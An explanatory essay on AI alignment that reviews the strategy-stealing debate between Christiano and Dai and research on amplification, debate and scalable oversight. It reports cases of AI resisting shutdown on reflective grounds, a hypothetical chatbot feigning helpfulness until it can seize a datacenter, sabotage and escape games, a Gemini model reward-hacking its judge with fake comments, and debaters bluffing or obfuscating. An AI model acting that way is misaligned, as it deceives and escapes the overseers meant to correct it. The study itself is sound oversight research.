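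In a later discussion, a reader illustrated the term with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the next move its policy network suggests, which is like a first impression. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the next move it would choose after an enormous search through possible continuations. Another comment described the ideal result of that reflection as the true probability of winning after each move. Suppose the network suggests capturing a knight, but the search finds that the capture loses the queen six moves later. Reflection changes which move AlphaZero chooses, but it is still choosing only the next move.

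The illustration also helps answer an objection from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. People like the taste of junk food even on reflection, and avoid it because of its later effects, so an AI that served their short-term preferences might give them junk food. Christiano replied that these preferences are about the near future, but that people rank the options partly by their later consequences. Similarly, AlphaZero chooses one move over another because of how the game is likely to end.

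Rice also pointed out that people change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that serves the reflective user may well make the current user unhappy. Dai applied this to the off switch, arguing that an AI may resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that people's preferences-on-reflection might not favour a corrigible AI, but suggested that people might want to enforce corrigibility in all cases anyway, for robustness. Dai added that the AI could learn the wrong way to reflect, or start from a mistaken model of the user's mind, and so wrongly conclude that the user would not want it to be corrigible.

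These preferences don't depend on whether the user can check what the AI does. AlphaZero's best move is still the best one even if nobody can explain or confirm it. Dai had tried to define the idea through evaluation, so that the AI should take an action if it can give an explanation that a hypothetical human, perhaps with AI assistants, would judge to be good. Christiano thought it a reasonable hypothesis that humans with AI help could capture preferences-on-reflection, but he did not define those preferences by such humans' judgments. This is why he answered "neither" to Rice's sixth question.

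### Four abilities that "understand" can cover

In everyday speech, "I understand this move" can mean several things. Suppose a club player asks a chess engine for advice while her opponent is attacking one of her rooks. The engine recommends leaving the rook where it is and moving her king one square forward.

Under Dai's definition, a person can understand an action that she would not have found herself. People often follow proofs and inventions that they could never have come up with. If understanding an action required being able to find it, an AI limited to understandable actions could save its users time but never give them a better plan than their own.

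She may still be able to follow why the move works. Her king was blocking her other rook's path to the edge of the board. If her opponent takes the first rook, the second can now move across and give checkmate. A coach could explain this in a minute. Other moves may have no such explanation. The engine might rank a move first because it leads to a slight advantage in four hundred different continuations, each for a different reason. She could understand any one of those continuations and still have no rationale for the move as a whole.

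Predicting what the move will do is different from both understanding and evaluating it. She might foresee that her opponent will take the rook without knowing whether losing it helps her. She might also be confident that the engine will win although she can't predict its later moves. If she could predict them all, she would play as well as the engine.

Finally, she can find out whether the move is good without understanding why. She could have the engine play against itself a thousand times from the position after the king move, and a thousand times from the position after the most natural alternative. If her side wins 700 games in the first set and 400 in the second, she has strong evidence that the king move is better. The evidence depends on how well the engine plays, since a weakness that both sides share would not show up in the results.

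Dai's "understandable" corresponds to following why an action works, and his "evaluable" to telling whether it is good. Neither definition includes prediction, but prediction matters for corrigibility. For example, a reliable score for the shipping purchase has to account for both the expected profit and who will control the firm afterwards.

Evaluation is also usually harder than it is in chess, where games are short, have a clear result and are easy to replay. Christiano notes in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that explanations become important when people may not be able to tell whether an AI has succeeded, when a task takes a very long time, or when letting the AI demonstrate its plan would give it a chance to interfere with their judgement. In such cases the evaluators have to rely partly on reasons, which a person or an assistant has to follow at least piece by piece.

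### Knowing how and knowing why

People can understand how to carry out a strategy without understanding why it succeeds. Biddulph (2025), in *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, calls the first procedural understanding and the second causal understanding. He knows that taking ibuprofen relieves pain, but not how it works. Conversely, he knows that a tightrope walker must keep their centre of gravity steady above the rope, but he could not do it himself.

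Dai's definition includes knowing the rationale, so it requires causal understanding. A user who could carry out every step of an AI's trading strategy but did not know why it made money would not understand it in his sense. In practice, the two kinds of understanding overlap more as the task becomes more demanding. A novice can improve at chess by learning how to play the Sicilian Defence, a standard opening for Black, but needs to know why it is effective to adapt it to unforeseen positions. In a comment on the post, Micah Carroll objected that causal knowledge can also be a hindrance, because a detailed model may be too complicated for a limited mind to use. Biddulph agreed that learning more about ibuprofen is probably a waste of effort for someone who only wants relief from ordinary pain.

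People supervising an AI can test a procedural explanation by giving it to a person or another AI, with no further help, and seeing whether the recipient can now solve new problems of the same kind. A causal explanation is much harder to check, because nobody can directly compare it with the AI's actual reasons. In Biddulph's example, "it answers questions in a friendly and helpful way" could accurately describe a chatbot's behaviour even if the chatbot behaves that way to make its overseers complacent until it can seize control of the datacenter. He hopes that a procedural explanation covering every situation would expose the plan, because it would have to include what the chatbot does when its overseers give it the permissions it is waiting for.

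Biddulph points out that an AI may learn rules of thumb in training that "just work", without knowing why they are effective. The AI could not teach people to understand such a strategy, in Dai's sense, unless someone else discovered why it worked. People could still evaluate the strategy if it had a long enough record of success. A strict limit to understandable actions would exclude it anyway, just as a similar rule would forbid doctors to prescribe an effective painkiller until they knew how it worked.

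## Why would a limit to understandable actions break the argument?

An AI limited to understandable actions would have to pass over some strategies that work. How far this damages the strategy-stealing argument depends on how much better those strategies are than the ones people can follow. Dai made the objection in a single parenthesis in the comments on Christiano's essay, and left most of its premises unstated. Spelled out, the objection is:

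1. Some strategies for gaining influence are superhuman, meaning that they are better than any that unaided humans would find.
2. Humans could not grasp the rationale of some of these strategies in time to use them, even with AI systems to teach them.
3. Some of the strategies that humans could not grasp would gain much more influence than the best strategy that they could.
4. An unaligned AI can find such a strategy and carry it out.
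5. A restricted AI, meaning one limited to understandable actions, never takes an action whose rationale its users cannot grasp.
6. Therefore, an unaligned AI has a strategy for which humans who rely on restricted AI have no analogue that gains about as much flexible influence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 5 only describes what a restricted AI is. Any of the other four could be false.

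Dai's wording, that a restricted AI can't steal a superhuman strategy, is too strong, because people can often understand an idea they would never have come up with, such as selling razors at a loss and making the money back on blades. The objection works only if some strategies are much better than the alternatives and people can't understand them even after a good explanation.

### Are there strategies that nobody could teach us?

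Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an interview released in October 2018, Christiano pointed out that a brain much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than a person, though people once considered chess a real test of intelligence. He believed that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but did not know how much better. He thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans badly at both. That is speculation, but premise 1 requires only that human planning falls short of the best possible planning somewhere that matters, and it would be surprising if it didn't.

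Premise 2, that teaching would sometimes fail, is harder to establish. Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can win by means we could not invent and would not understand even if we glimpsed them in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone from the eleventh century who is shown a sketch of an air conditioner and would not recognise it as a clever way to cool a house. A related entry, *strong uncontainability*, lists some of the knowledge they would lack, including how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

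The air conditioner example shows that people can fail to see the merit of a plan even when it is in front of them. But a teacher could explain pressure, temperature and electricity to a medieval builder, who would then understand the sketch. The entry's definition includes such cases, since it covers strategies that we would not expect to work "without being told further background facts". Premise 2 requires a stronger claim, that for some strategies no feasible amount of background would be enough. The rationale might be too large for one brain to hold, for example because it consists of thousands of unrelated details, or the background might take ten years to teach when the opportunity lasts a week.

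Christiano had described a similar problem himself, about a year before Dai's comment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its users can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they refuse, he said, they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

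The accelerator example supports the claim that some good reasons may be beyond human understanding, but it provides little evidence about premise 3. A large space of options may contain little of value. If physicists can understand another design that works just as well, they lose nothing by rejecting one they can't understand, however many other such designs they also reject.

A worse accelerator also matters much less if nobody else is building one. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were completely secure, cautious people could stay on their own land, take things slowly and work to understand each proposal. But most resources are still unclaimed, and whoever develops technology faster will claim more of them. He guessed that without competition the problem might still be about a third as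 large, because people would hurry to become richer anyway. The objection is therefore that a restricted AI may fall behind its competitors even if it does well by any ordinary standard.

### The dispute over cryptic strategies

Earlier in the same discussion, Dai had proposed adding "cryptic strategies" to Christiano's list of failures. An unaligned AI might form a long-term plan that the aligned AI cannot observe or understand. This could happen because the aligned AI is trying to satisfy the short-term preferences of humans, who cannot observe or understand the plan either.

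Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watching its rival and copying what it did. It would therefore not matter if the rival kept its plan secret.

Dai asked how an aligned AI could use the same procedure as an unaligned one. An unaligned AI presumably starts from its final goal and works out how to get there, but the aligned AI, as Dai understood Christiano's design, has no final goal and only follows its users' short-term wishes. Christiano answered that the aligned AI would look for a strategy that is good for the user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it should do no worse than if it looked for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

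This answer seems sufficient for the question it addresses. An AI does not need a final goal to see that money, computers and reliable allies will be useful, so Dai was probably wrong if he meant that the aligned AI would have no procedure at all. His next question was harder to answer. To Dai, "good for the user" seemed to mean good in the long run, and Christiano had elsewhere warned against an AI that plans that way. Christiano's example was an AI that forms a picture of its user's values and then works out which behaviour is best according to those values. He thought such an AI would never be robustly corrigible, because it has no reason to defer to the user once it has the picture.

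Christiano said he had something different in mind. His AI would gather whatever its user considers valuable, as long as she would find the tradeoffs acceptable. It would get into a good position and ask her later what to do with it. Dai then asked what would happen if the user didn't realise that some resource was valuable. He included resources other than money, such as strategic locations, reputations, and technologies that take a long time to develop. If the user has to work out which of these to pursue today, her AI is limited to human long-term planning while its competitors can plan at a superhuman level.

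Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to work it out. If she expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more useful than those her AI is gathering, then in her view her AI would do better by copying the other agents. An AI that understood this argument would copy them. He added that he might be missing something.

Dai's original comment also described a scenario in which copying a rival is a mistake. The rival searches for a statement that the aligned AI cannot ask its human about and that, if true, would make the rival likely to win a future war. The rival adopts a strong belief in the statement, waits for the aligned AI to do the same, and then offers a peace deal on terms that greatly favour itself. Christiano was not sure he understood the scenario, but he thought his earlier reply covered it, since his AI would not copy its rival's beliefs. A strategy that nobody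 on the human side understands may be a trap, which gives people a reason to limit the AI to actions they understand.

### Conceiving a plan, executing it, and having permission

In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, sorts the ways strategy-stealing can fail and distinguishes being unable to conceive of a strategy from being unable to execute it. A hedge fund may not know how a competitor makes money because the competitor keeps its methods secret. Or it may know that the competitor trains a machine learning model on past prices, but have no engineers who could do the same. Similarly, people know that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through huge numbers of possible continuations, but they can't do that in their heads.

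The two abilities can partly substitute for each other. If the fund had the competitor's source code and data, it could run the same model without competent engineers. A fund with extremely capable staff might need no strategy more detailed than "do the best thing to make money".

An aligned AI that matches its rival in ability has neither problem. It can think of the rival's plan, or one like it, and carry it out. Limiting the AI to understandable actions creates a further obstacle, which Xu does not discuss. The AI may have a plan and the means to carry it out, but it is not allowed to act when its users cannot understand the plan.

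Christiano's reply about procedures stops working here. Xu similarly recommends stealing "cognitive strategies" instead of actions. If an unaligned AI gained power by killing everyone, humans could not benefit from copying that action, but they might be able to use the kind of thinking that produced such a clever plan. A restricted AI could do this thinking as well as its rival, but it would still have to discard some of the results. Using the rival's search procedure therefore guarantees an equally good strategy only if the AI is free to use whatever the search finds.

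Christiano conceded that narrow value learning alone would probably not produce an aligned and competitive AI, but for a different reason. He does not intend it, or the related methods of imitating the user and seeking the user's approval, to produce an AI more capable than its overseer. An AI trained with these methods could find a superhuman strategy only if its overseer was already superhuman, whereas an AI limited to understandable actions might find one and be unable to use it. For the AI that people would deploy, Christiano proposed using an even smarter AI as the overseer. That overseer's judgement of which resources are worth having would reflect everything unaligned AIs know on the subject, but he did not promise that humans would be able to follow its reasons.

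### The chess player's dilemma

Dai used an example from chess to answer the suggestion that the user's AI could simply do what others are doing. If he were playing against a superhuman AI, he could see that it was gathering more useful resources, since its pieces kept taking up better positions, and he could agree in the abstract that such positions were worth having. But he still wouldn't know what move to make. He wrote that he could only hand all of his decisions to his own AI, which would have to aim directly at winning and ignore any preferences he had about how to win.

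Suppose he instead consulted an engine but accepted only moves whose reasons he could understand. If its first choice made no sense to him, he would go down its list until he found a move that did. He would play much better than he could alone, because the engine would show him good ideas he had missed and stop him making blunders. But if his opponent were an equally strong engine, it would always play its first choice, and a few weaker moves could be enough for him to lose.

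In a separate comment, Dai summed up his view as a tension between corrigibility and competitiveness. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes is less competitive, and he counted failing to understand a complex or subtle strategy as one of those mistakes.

Dai thought that this tension lay behind many of the failures on Christiano's list. He wanted someone to describe exactly what a human and an AI do together when they "steal" a strategy, and how they stay competitive in the long run while the human stays in control. Until then, he thought it unjustified to treat successful strategy-stealing as the default.

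The chess example makes the tension look easier to resolve than it is. A player who lets an engine choose every move gives up nothing important, because the rules fix the goal in advance and the engine cannot keep the victory for itself. Someone who let an AI make every decision about her money, factories and political alliances could end up with no way to take them back, so she, unlike the chess player, has a reason to ask for explanations.

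Christiano's appeal to preferences-on-reflection removes part of the difficulty. An AI that perfectly served its user's considered wishes could take the best action without having to explain it, so it would face no conflict between winning and obeying. But people still have to find out whether their AI is serving those wishes. If they check by insisting on understanding every action, the AI is again at a disadvantage because it can only take actions they understand. The conflict is therefore strongest for people who have no other way to check.

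### A simple model of the cost

Premise 3, that the excluded strategies are much better, is a claim about quantities, and a small model helps to show what it depends on. Let *A* be the set of all actions open to an AI, let *U* be the subset that its users can understand, and let *v*(*a*) be the influence that action *a* would gain. The cost of the restriction is then:

cost = (highest *v* in *A*) − (highest *v* in *U*)

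The loss from the restriction can't be negative, because every action in *U* is also in *A*. It is zero whenever people understand the best action in *A*. Excluding more actions increases the loss only if it makes the best remaining action worse.

For example, suppose the AI has 1,000,000 possible actions whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution, so most are close to average and very good ones are rare. The best action will be worth about 4.9 standard deviations more than the average. If users understand a random sample of 1,000 actions, the best of those will be worth about 3.2 standard deviations more than the average.

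| Actions that users understand | Best of them, in standard deviations above average | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 4.39 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.4 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many actions an advanced AI would have to choose from or how their values would be distributed. In this example, users who understand only one action in a thousand keep two thirds of the advantage that the best action has over an average one, because the value of the best option rises only slowly as the list of options gets longer.

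The importance of a gap of 1.6 standard deviations depends on how much a standard deviation is worth. If an average action earns $1 million and the standard deviation is $100,000, the unrestricted AI earns about $1.49 million and the restricted one $1.32 million, or 11% less. The restricted AI falls further behind if a few actions are worth far more than the rest, as is common with inventions and new companies. If each standard deviation doubled an action's value instead of adding a fixed amount, the unrestricted AI would typically gain about three times as much as the restricted one.

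The loss from the restriction also depends on which actions users understand. Suppose that better actions tend to be harder to follow, with a correlation of 0.5 between value and difficulty, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If users understand only the easiest 1,000 actions, the best of these will be only a little more than one standard deviation above average, and the loss rises from 1.6 to about 3.7 standard deviations. If better actions instead tend to be easier to follow, with an equally strong correlation, the loss falls to about 0.3. The restriction could therefore be a minor or a severe handicap, even with the same number of understandable actions.

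There are reasons to expect either pattern. Most of the things an AI could do are pointless and have no rationale for anyone to understand, so an action that makes sense to people is probably better than one picked at random. This is a reason to think that limiting an AI to understandable actions would make it only slightly less effective.

Among actions that are already fairly good, competition may reverse the correlation, since people and weaker AI systems will have taken the good opportunities that were easy to see. 80,000 Hours recorded a remark from Christiano that fits this worry, although he was making a different point. He thought that the first human-level AI would be unable to take over every computer on the internet, because much dumber AIs would already have taken over the easy ones. The most capable systems would then be left with the opportunities everyone else had missed. The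 correlation near the top of the list matters most, because the unrestricted AI chooses from there.

### Teaching, delegating and accepting the next best plan

A defender of the restriction could reply that good strategies are often hard to find but easy to teach, so the AI could find them and teach them to its users. In the model, teaching an action moves it into *U*. The AI can choose what to teach, so it only has to explain the most valuable of the million actions. If it could explain the single best action, the restriction would not reduce the value it could achieve. Treating *U* as a random sample of 1,000 actions is therefore too pessimistic for an AI that teaches well. Games provide some evidence about how much people can learn from a superhuman player.

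Teaching takes time, though, and the delay matters more when the world is changing quickly. If resources grow by 10% a year, waiting a month to act reduces what users end up with by less than 1%. If resources double every month, the same wait reduces it by half. Human attention is also scarce. Users might spend a week learning why they should buy a company, but not a week on each of the thousand decisions involved in running it.

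Another reply is that people can follow the plan and leave the details to the AI. A user may understand that a chip factory will be profitable because demand for chips is growing faster than supply. She does not have to understand the thousands of engineering choices that go into building it. People already work this way. No physicist can explain every component of the largest particle accelerators, and a rule requiring this would have kept people from building them.

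This reply applies the restriction to whole plans instead of individual choices, and whether it works depends on how much of the advantage comes from the plan and how much from the details. For the factory, the main idea may be worth more than any of the details. For a trading fund, "buy what is underpriced" is a plan that anyone can follow, and all the profit comes from knowing what is underpriced. Xu observes that a vague strategy is enough for a sufficiently competent executor, so an AI could turn a plan that its users understand in one sentence into something as effective as the rival's.

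But the vaguer the plan, the less its users learn by understanding it. If the factory's AI controls the design of every chip, it could include a flaw that lets it take over the machines that use the chips, and a user who knew only the business case would not know about it. A limit on plans is less of a handicap than a limit on every choice largely because it gives the AI more freedom, including the freedom to do things its users would want to prevent.

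The remaining reply is that, although some excellent strategies will stay out of reach, the best understandable one may be almost as good. There are often several ways to get the same result. Physicists who reject an accelerator design they can't understand might reach the same energies with a familiar design and a longer tunnel, at a higher price. An investor who can't follow the best trade may find another that earns nearly as much. This is plausible wherever people can make up for a less clever method by using more money, materials or time.

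Small losses are less likely to be tolerable where only relative performance counts. Two chess moves can look almost equally good, yet one may hold a draw while the other leads to a forced loss thirty moves later. A company that finishes a day late in a race for a patent may get nothing. Small losses can also compound when the same parties compete repeatedly. A restricted AI that gives up 5% on a single large project is much better off than one that gives up 5% on every move against an opponent that gives up nothing.

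## Can people judge actions they do not understand?

Dai's objection applies to an AI that may act only on reasons its users can follow. The strategy-stealing argument could still hold if users can reliably score proposals they cannot follow, even as the AI becomes able to devise more advanced ones.

The earlier example of a million possible actions gives a rough idea of how accurate the scores have to be. Suppose the user can now score every action, but each score is the action's true value plus a random error. She chooses the action with the highest score. That score is probably partly due to luck, so on average the action she chooses is worth less than the best one.

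| Typical size of the error, in standard deviations of value | True value of the chosen action | Cost compared with perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.86 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.35 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2.7 |

If the errors are as large as the differences between actions, she does only slightly better than someone who perfectly understands a random thousand of the million actions. The figures in the table also depend on the errors being random. If developers train an AI to get high scores, training will favour actions that the scoring procedure overrates, and the loss could be much larger.

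### Scoring a proposal piece by piece

Christiano's first method combines approval-directed agents with amplification. An approval-directed agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly. It has no long-term goal of its own to rank actions by, so any thinking about long-term consequences has to enter through the overseer's rating. Amplification is the part of IDA in which AI assistants make her more capable. One round of training goes like this:

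1. The AI proposes an action and gives its reasons.
2. The overseer breaks the question of how good the action is into smaller questions and gives these to her assistants, who may break them down further.
3. The assistants send back their answers, and she combines them into a score.
4. Developers train a new AI to propose actions that would score highly.
5. Copies of the new AI serve as assistants in the next round.

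The overseer has to go through this procedure only for a sample of proposals, because the new AI learns to anticipate the result.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano gives the example of a particle accelerator that an AI defends with an argument about physics that people can't understand. The overseer might start with ten questions, including whether the magnets will be strong enough, whether the beam will stay stable, and whether any component could serve a purpose that nobody asked for. The assistant responsible for the beam asks ten more, such as whether the AI's simulation reproduces measurements from existing accelerators. Two levels further down, a question may be whether one line of algebra follows from the previous one, which a student could check in a minute.

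If the overseer asks ten questions about a design, and each question leads to ten more at the next level, there are 10,000 questions at the fourth level. She reads only the answers to her own ten. If nine are favourable and the tenth is that the project will probably go 20% over budget, she might give the design a score of 0.8. She has good reason for that score, although neither she nor any of her assistants understands the whole argument.

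People can sometimes judge an action by checking its results, without an explanation of why it works. Discussing this kind of oversight, Christiano said that the AI's "explanation" could be that the action works and that the overseer can look for herself. For the accelerator, the assistants could build one magnet and measure its field. Similarly, a program can verify every line of a proof that no mathematician can follow.

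Errors are a problem in a procedure this large. If each of the 10,000 answers has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about one in 22,000. If three assistants answer each question and the majority decides, the chance that all 10,000 are right rises to 97%, but only if the assistants make their mistakes independently, and copies of the same AI are likely to make the same mistakes.

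Christiano set out what the method requires in *Concrete approval-directed agents*. One condition, which he calls explicability, is that an AI must be nearly as good at explaining its choices as at making them. The explanations may take longer to produce than the choices, but they must be rigorous enough for the overseer to tell correct actions from incorrect ones. Another condition, soundness, is that the overseer and her assistants can prevent the AI from learning to undermine the evaluation. An AI would violate soundness if it discovered a phrase that makes every assistant answer "yes".

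Explicability seems the harder condition to meet as AI improves. A reader suggested that the overseer is at a disadvantage because the AI has absorbed lessons from all its training data. For example, an AI trained on millions of hours of beam measurements might favour a magnet setting only because similar settings have worked. The overseer's assistants could test that setting, but they could not repeat all of the AI's training for every choice it makes. Christiano agreed that reasoning from what has worked before is too important to leave out, but thought that relying on it brings back some of the risk of approving something unsafe.

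### The overseer has to know what the AI knows

Christiano later sketched an AI that would keep people safe while they decide what they want, preserve as many options for them as it can, and then do what they ask. Its score would be the product of many judgements. After each short period, perhaps an hour, a person would judge how much value was lost as she became who she is now. Much later, once she was wiser than the AI, she would also score its conduct as a whole.

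Multiplying the scores protects her from manipulation. If the AI killed her and put a robot accomplice in her place, the score for that hour would be about zero, and so would the product, whatever the accomplice said afterwards. Whoever makes the hourly judgements also only has to detect tampering, so they don't need to know what people will end up valuing.

Christiano wrote that even for this more modest task, the oversight process must be "epistemically competitive" with the AI, meaning that the overseers understand whatever subtle things the AI understands about its environment. If the AI knows that a certain gas makes people agreeable and the overseers don't, they might give full marks for an hour in which it used the gas. He said he spent almost all of his time on this requirement and considered it the main part of the safety problem.

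Overseers who know less than the AI will reject some excellent actions and approve others that reduce their own influence. The requirement to know what the AI knows applies to the whole oversight procedure, including all the assistants, so no single human has to meet it alone.

### Two AIs argue and a person decides

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a second method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems of equal ability argue for opposite answers, a judge decides which is right, and developers reward the winner. The three researchers hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so training would favour honest arguments.

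*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI, the programmer, writes a large change to a piece of software, and another, the critic, looks for faults in it. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The programmer goes through the calculation step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on a function from a standard library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company's servers run a different version, which does not match that documentation. A human judge can look up the version and settle the dispute without reading the rest of the program.

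Debate needs far less checking than amplification because the debaters choose what to examine. If each question splits into ten more, four levels deep, the judge follows one path through the tree instead of collecting 10,000 answers. If the critic can find the weakest point and the programmer can't defend it, the judge doesn't need to see the other branches.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge can use a debate with the right structure to settle problems that are much too hard for her to solve. The game of Hex shows why. If two perfect players disagree about who can win from a position, they can play the game out, and a child can see whose chain connects their two sides of the board. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which real AI systems do not have.

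Early experiments on debate had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts that they could not read in full. In 2023, Julian Michael and others compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Judges who could not see the text were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text. Debate did not consistently help judges who could see all the evidence.

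Consultancy resembles how people usually consult a chatbot. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in the 2023 consultancies made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But the researchers in these studies made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this can make consultancy look worse than it is, because an adviser free to choose would often have given the right answer.

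### How far can a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. Scalable oversight is the field's name for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent who tries to get past it:

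- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for deliberate sabotage in a computer program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" compares the models' general ability using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. When the AI is rated 400 points above its overseer, the paper estimates that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge tossing a coin would be right half the time in Debate, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight.

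These estimates already include help from intermediate overseers. An overseer checks a slightly stronger AI, which then checks one slightly stronger still, and so on up to the target AI. Every check must succeed, so three checks that are each 80% reliable give a 51% chance of overall success. Success rates fell further as the target AI became stronger.

In Debate, stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no better at getting their side accepted. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the saboteurs more than the auditors, mostly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked. They were hardly any better at hiding it. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they deceived the overseers only because the researchers told them to, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The difference between the games is more informative because it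 suggests that people can choose forms of oversight in which extra ability mainly benefits the overseer.

Elasky and co-authors examined when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the strong model argued for its own answer without a critic. For three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

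One successful pair is close to what strategy-stealing requires. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5%. A critic improved the judge's score by 14 points. With the critic's help, the judge could therefore better assess solutions that it would rarely have found itself.

Elasky and colleagues found that in all three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When both conditions held, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. The study tested only five pairs, too few to establish a general rule, and all the tasks had answers that a program could check.

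Carro and her co-authors tested human judges on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after.

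The improvement is large, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better. When several people read a debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that human oversight by debate is promising and that using weaker AI judges instead is riskier.

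### What happens when developers train on the scores?

In most of these experiments, nobody trained the AI to win. Approval-directed agents and debaters would train on the judges' verdicts for a long time, giving them many chances to find the judges' weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement.

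Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge into its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak.

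Debate's peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% of problems solved instead of 72.6%. A model trained with rewards based on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The remaining 2.6 percentage points are the measured competitive disadvantage of relying on a weak judge in this one setting, where the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The disadvantage could be much larger where the judge is further behind or a correct answer is harder to define.

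Debate also needed length limits. In preliminary tests without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable again.

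### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate works only if an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. In experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, debaters sometimes made obfuscated arguments, in which everyone could tell that something was wrong but nobody could say where.

For example, suppose two debaters argue before a judge about whether a very large number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to challenge. If he picks a range without a factor, the judge sees a true claim and sides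 with the dishonest debater.

An AI could defend a plan in the same way, by breaking a false claim such as "this company will remain under your control" into thousands of plausible claims about contracts, suppliers and software. The overseer can't solve this by rejecting every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would also reject every sound argument.

One way out is to make debaters write out a complete argument that a human could check. An honest debater can always win such a debate efficiently, according to a proof from 2023, but a programmer would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. This gives up much of what made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the role of the second debater:

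1. The prover breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely various combinations of these claims are to be true. He does not have to find the false one.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability she considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.
5. The prover earns more the larger the estimator's error was, provided that she named its direction correctly.

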